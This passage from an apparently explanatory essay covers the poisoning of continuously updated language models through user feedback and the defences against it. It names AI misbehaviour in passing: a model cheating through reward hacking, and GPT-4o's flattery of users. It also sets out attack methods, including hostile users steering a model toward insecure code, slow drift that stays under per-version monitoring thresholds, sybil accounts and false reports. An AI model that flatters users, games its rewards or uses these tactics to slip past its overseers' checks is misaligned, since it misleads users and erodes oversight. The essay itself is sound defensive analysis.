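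Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with, because people trying to finish their work will notice a model that cheats, and each attempted hack becomes a bug report. Their argument depends on users wanting good code and doesn't address hostile users. Someone who wanted Composer to write insecure code could keep its insecure edits and complain about its secure ones. The volume of data in each cycle should dilute the effect of a few malicious accounts, although the experiments on backdoors suggest that dilution protects much less well against behaviour that honest users rarely encounter.

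OpenAI released updates much less often, making five major ones to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in roughly the model's first year. Each combined many separately tested changes. In its account of Gmail, Google confirms that user reports entered the filter's training data but doesn't say how often it retrained the filter. These first-hand descriptions cover different years and kinds of product, so they don't show how often companies in the industry typically update their models.

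The difference in speed affects how much damage a mistake can do. OpenAI recognised the flattery about three days after the release began. A company releasing a new version every five hours could release 14 in that time, each trained on reactions to a flawed predecessor.

### What goes unreported

Other lists of real attacks are also short. A data poisoning memo from the Israeli security institute INSS (2026) lists only four prominent real-world cases: Tay, attacks on datasets drawn from Wikipedia and the image collection LAION, the state-level Pravda network campaign, and a research study of the blood-thinning drug warfarin. Only Tay involved a system that was talking to the people who influenced it.

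The known attacks were all conspicuous. Tay's tweets were public, Gmail's spammers sent reports in bulk, and the malware samples had identical compile times. A careful attacker would avoid such signs, and MITRE D3FEND's *Poison Training Data* warns that vulnerabilities created by poisoned data may not be easy to detect. If crude and quiet attacks were equally common, and operators noticed 80% of the crude ones and 2% of the quiet ones, they would record 40 crude attacks for every quiet one. Companies may also choose not to publish what they find.

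The record also doesn't rule out that attackers use gradients, because a poisoned file doesn't reveal whether its creator calculated a gradient, used a simple tool or got lucky. Gradient attacks may be happening unnoticed, or attackers may be ignoring them because false reports and malicious prompts are easier. The few recorded incidents are consistent with both possibilities, so they don't show how common gradient attacks are.

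### Controlling who supplies the data

Operators can limit the influence of poisoned data without knowing how an attacker made it. Bursztein recommends making sure that no small group of users or internet addresses supplies a large fraction of the training data. An operator can cap each person's contributions or give each successive report less weight. For example, if a user's first report counts fully, the second counts for a half, the third for a third, and so on, 1,000 reports from one account have a total weight of about 7.5.

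But 1,000 accounts that each send one report still have a total weight of 1,000. Bursztein says such limits have helped create a black market in accounts and internet addresses. The limits make an attack more expensive but don't cap its size. The dispute over how many participants an attacker could control in federated learning is also mainly about this cost.

Requiring proof of identity makes extra accounts harder to obtain. Cryptographic signatures, which Farhadkhani and colleagues recommend, can prove that data came from a particular account or device and that nobody altered it in transit. They can't prove that the data is true, and an attacker who takes over a real person's computer can sign false data as that person. After an attack, the operator can use records of who supplied what to find every contribution from a compromised account. Removing the effect of those contributions from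 the weights may require retraining without them.

Attackers can also exploit the penalties. Bursztein describes people using false complaints to harm competitors, and giving fake likes to innocent users' content so that the platform punishes those users. Operators should therefore check whether feedback is genuine, combine it with other evidence before acting on it, and not assume that whoever benefits from an attack is responsible.

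Waiting before training on new data gives the operator time to find patterns that aren't visible in a single example, such as many files with the same compile time. However, an attacker who spreads contributions over months may leave no such pattern. Delay also makes the model less current. It would be a further problem for Cursor, whose training works best on reactions to the version being updated. Older data would make training harder and increase the risk of optimising the reward past the point where it improves the model.

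Limiting what attackers can observe helps against those who adjust their data as the model changes. Bursztein advises giving little feedback, delaying it where possible, and withholding confidence scores. This makes it harder to tell whether a poisoned example worked, but an attacker can still learn something from ordinary use. For example, a spammer can send messages to their own Gmail account and check whether they land in the inbox or the spam folder.

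### Tests, staged release and rollback

An operator can run a new model alongside the old one on the same requests without showing the new model's answers to users, which Bursztein calls a dark launch. If the two models disagree unusually often, the operator can investigate before release. The operator then gives the new model to a small fraction of users. A targeted attack that affects only a few rare requests can go undetected in both stages.

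A slow attack can go unnoticed if the operator compares each new version only with the previous one. Suppose the operator investigates whenever a new version changes more than 1% of answers, and an attacker changes a different 0.5% each time. After 20 versions, the attacker has changed 10% of answers without triggering an investigation. On a five-hour update cycle, that takes a little over four days. Also comparing each version with an older one would reveal the drift, but some of the difference would come from legitimate learning.

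A fixed test set can measure changes that build up over many updates, as well as the latest one. Bursztein's "golden dataset" contains known attacks and normal content that every new version must classify correctly before release. It detects only the failures it covers. OpenAI's tests didn't cover flattery, and Metales and Grabenheinrich found that a test of unrelated facts did little to keep lies out. The operator also has to update the dataset without letting the model's attackers influence it.

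After the GPT-4o problem, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery, treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, and consider an early trial with volunteers. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, because expert testers had noticed something that the metrics did not show. But testers can't spend days with each model if a new one arrives every five hours.

When these checks fail, the operator can restore a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. This undoes any change made after the checkpoint was saved, even one nobody understands. OpenAI knew which version to restore because the flattery appeared immediately after a release. With a backdoor or an accumulative attack, the most recent version that appears to work may already contain the harmful changes. Restoring an older version discards more of what the model learned from legitimate data. The operator also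 has to remove the poisoned data from storage, or the next round of training could reintroduce the harmful changes.

### Current official guidance

Security guidance for language models focuses more on prompts than on poisoned updates. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, put prompt injection first in its 2025 list for language models. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, so the attack works even if the weights never change. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reports that prompt injection became a recurring problem in deployed products during 2025.

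NIST argued in June 2026 that developers can't secure a model once and then leave it alone. It recommended that they constantly search for new attacks, continuously update the model's guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is for new attacks to take too many resources to find, since no defence will stop them all.

The recommendation draws on a proof by NIST's Apostol Vassilev (2025) in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*. The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some truths unprovable. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt with harmless text. Only finitely many computer programs are n bits or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt, so programs that short can't produce most forbidden prompts.

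Suppose a checker could prove, for some prompt, that no program shorter than n bits can output it. A program could then search through possible proofs until it found one of this kind, and output the prompt. The search program only needs to store n and some fixed instructions. Storing n takes about 20 bits when n is a million, so with a large enough n the whole program is shorter than n bits. It would then have output a prompt that no program that short can output, which is a contradiction. The checker therefore can't prove every truth about forbidden prompts.

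Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompt will get past any fixed guardrails. The proof doesn't show this, because its unprovable statements are about the length of programs, not whether a prompt is harmful. A guardrail that refused every request would stop every harmful prompt, though the model would be useless. Stronger support for NIST's advice comes from the growing number of successful attacks Vassilev cites, including tests in which malicious prompts defeated AI agents nearly every time.

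This suggests that freezing a model is only a partial defence. Fixed weights prevent poisoning through updates, but they also give attackers an unchanging target. An attack prompt that works today will keep working until the operator changes something. The operator can often make that change in a separate filter, without changing the model's weights.

Operators can also follow NIST's advice without training on whatever users submit, because the attacks used for updates can come from their own testers, whose labels are more trustworthy than strangers'. If an operator also trains automatically on attacks that users report, people can report ordinary requests as attacks and teach the system to refuse them, just as spammers tried to teach Gmail to accept spam.
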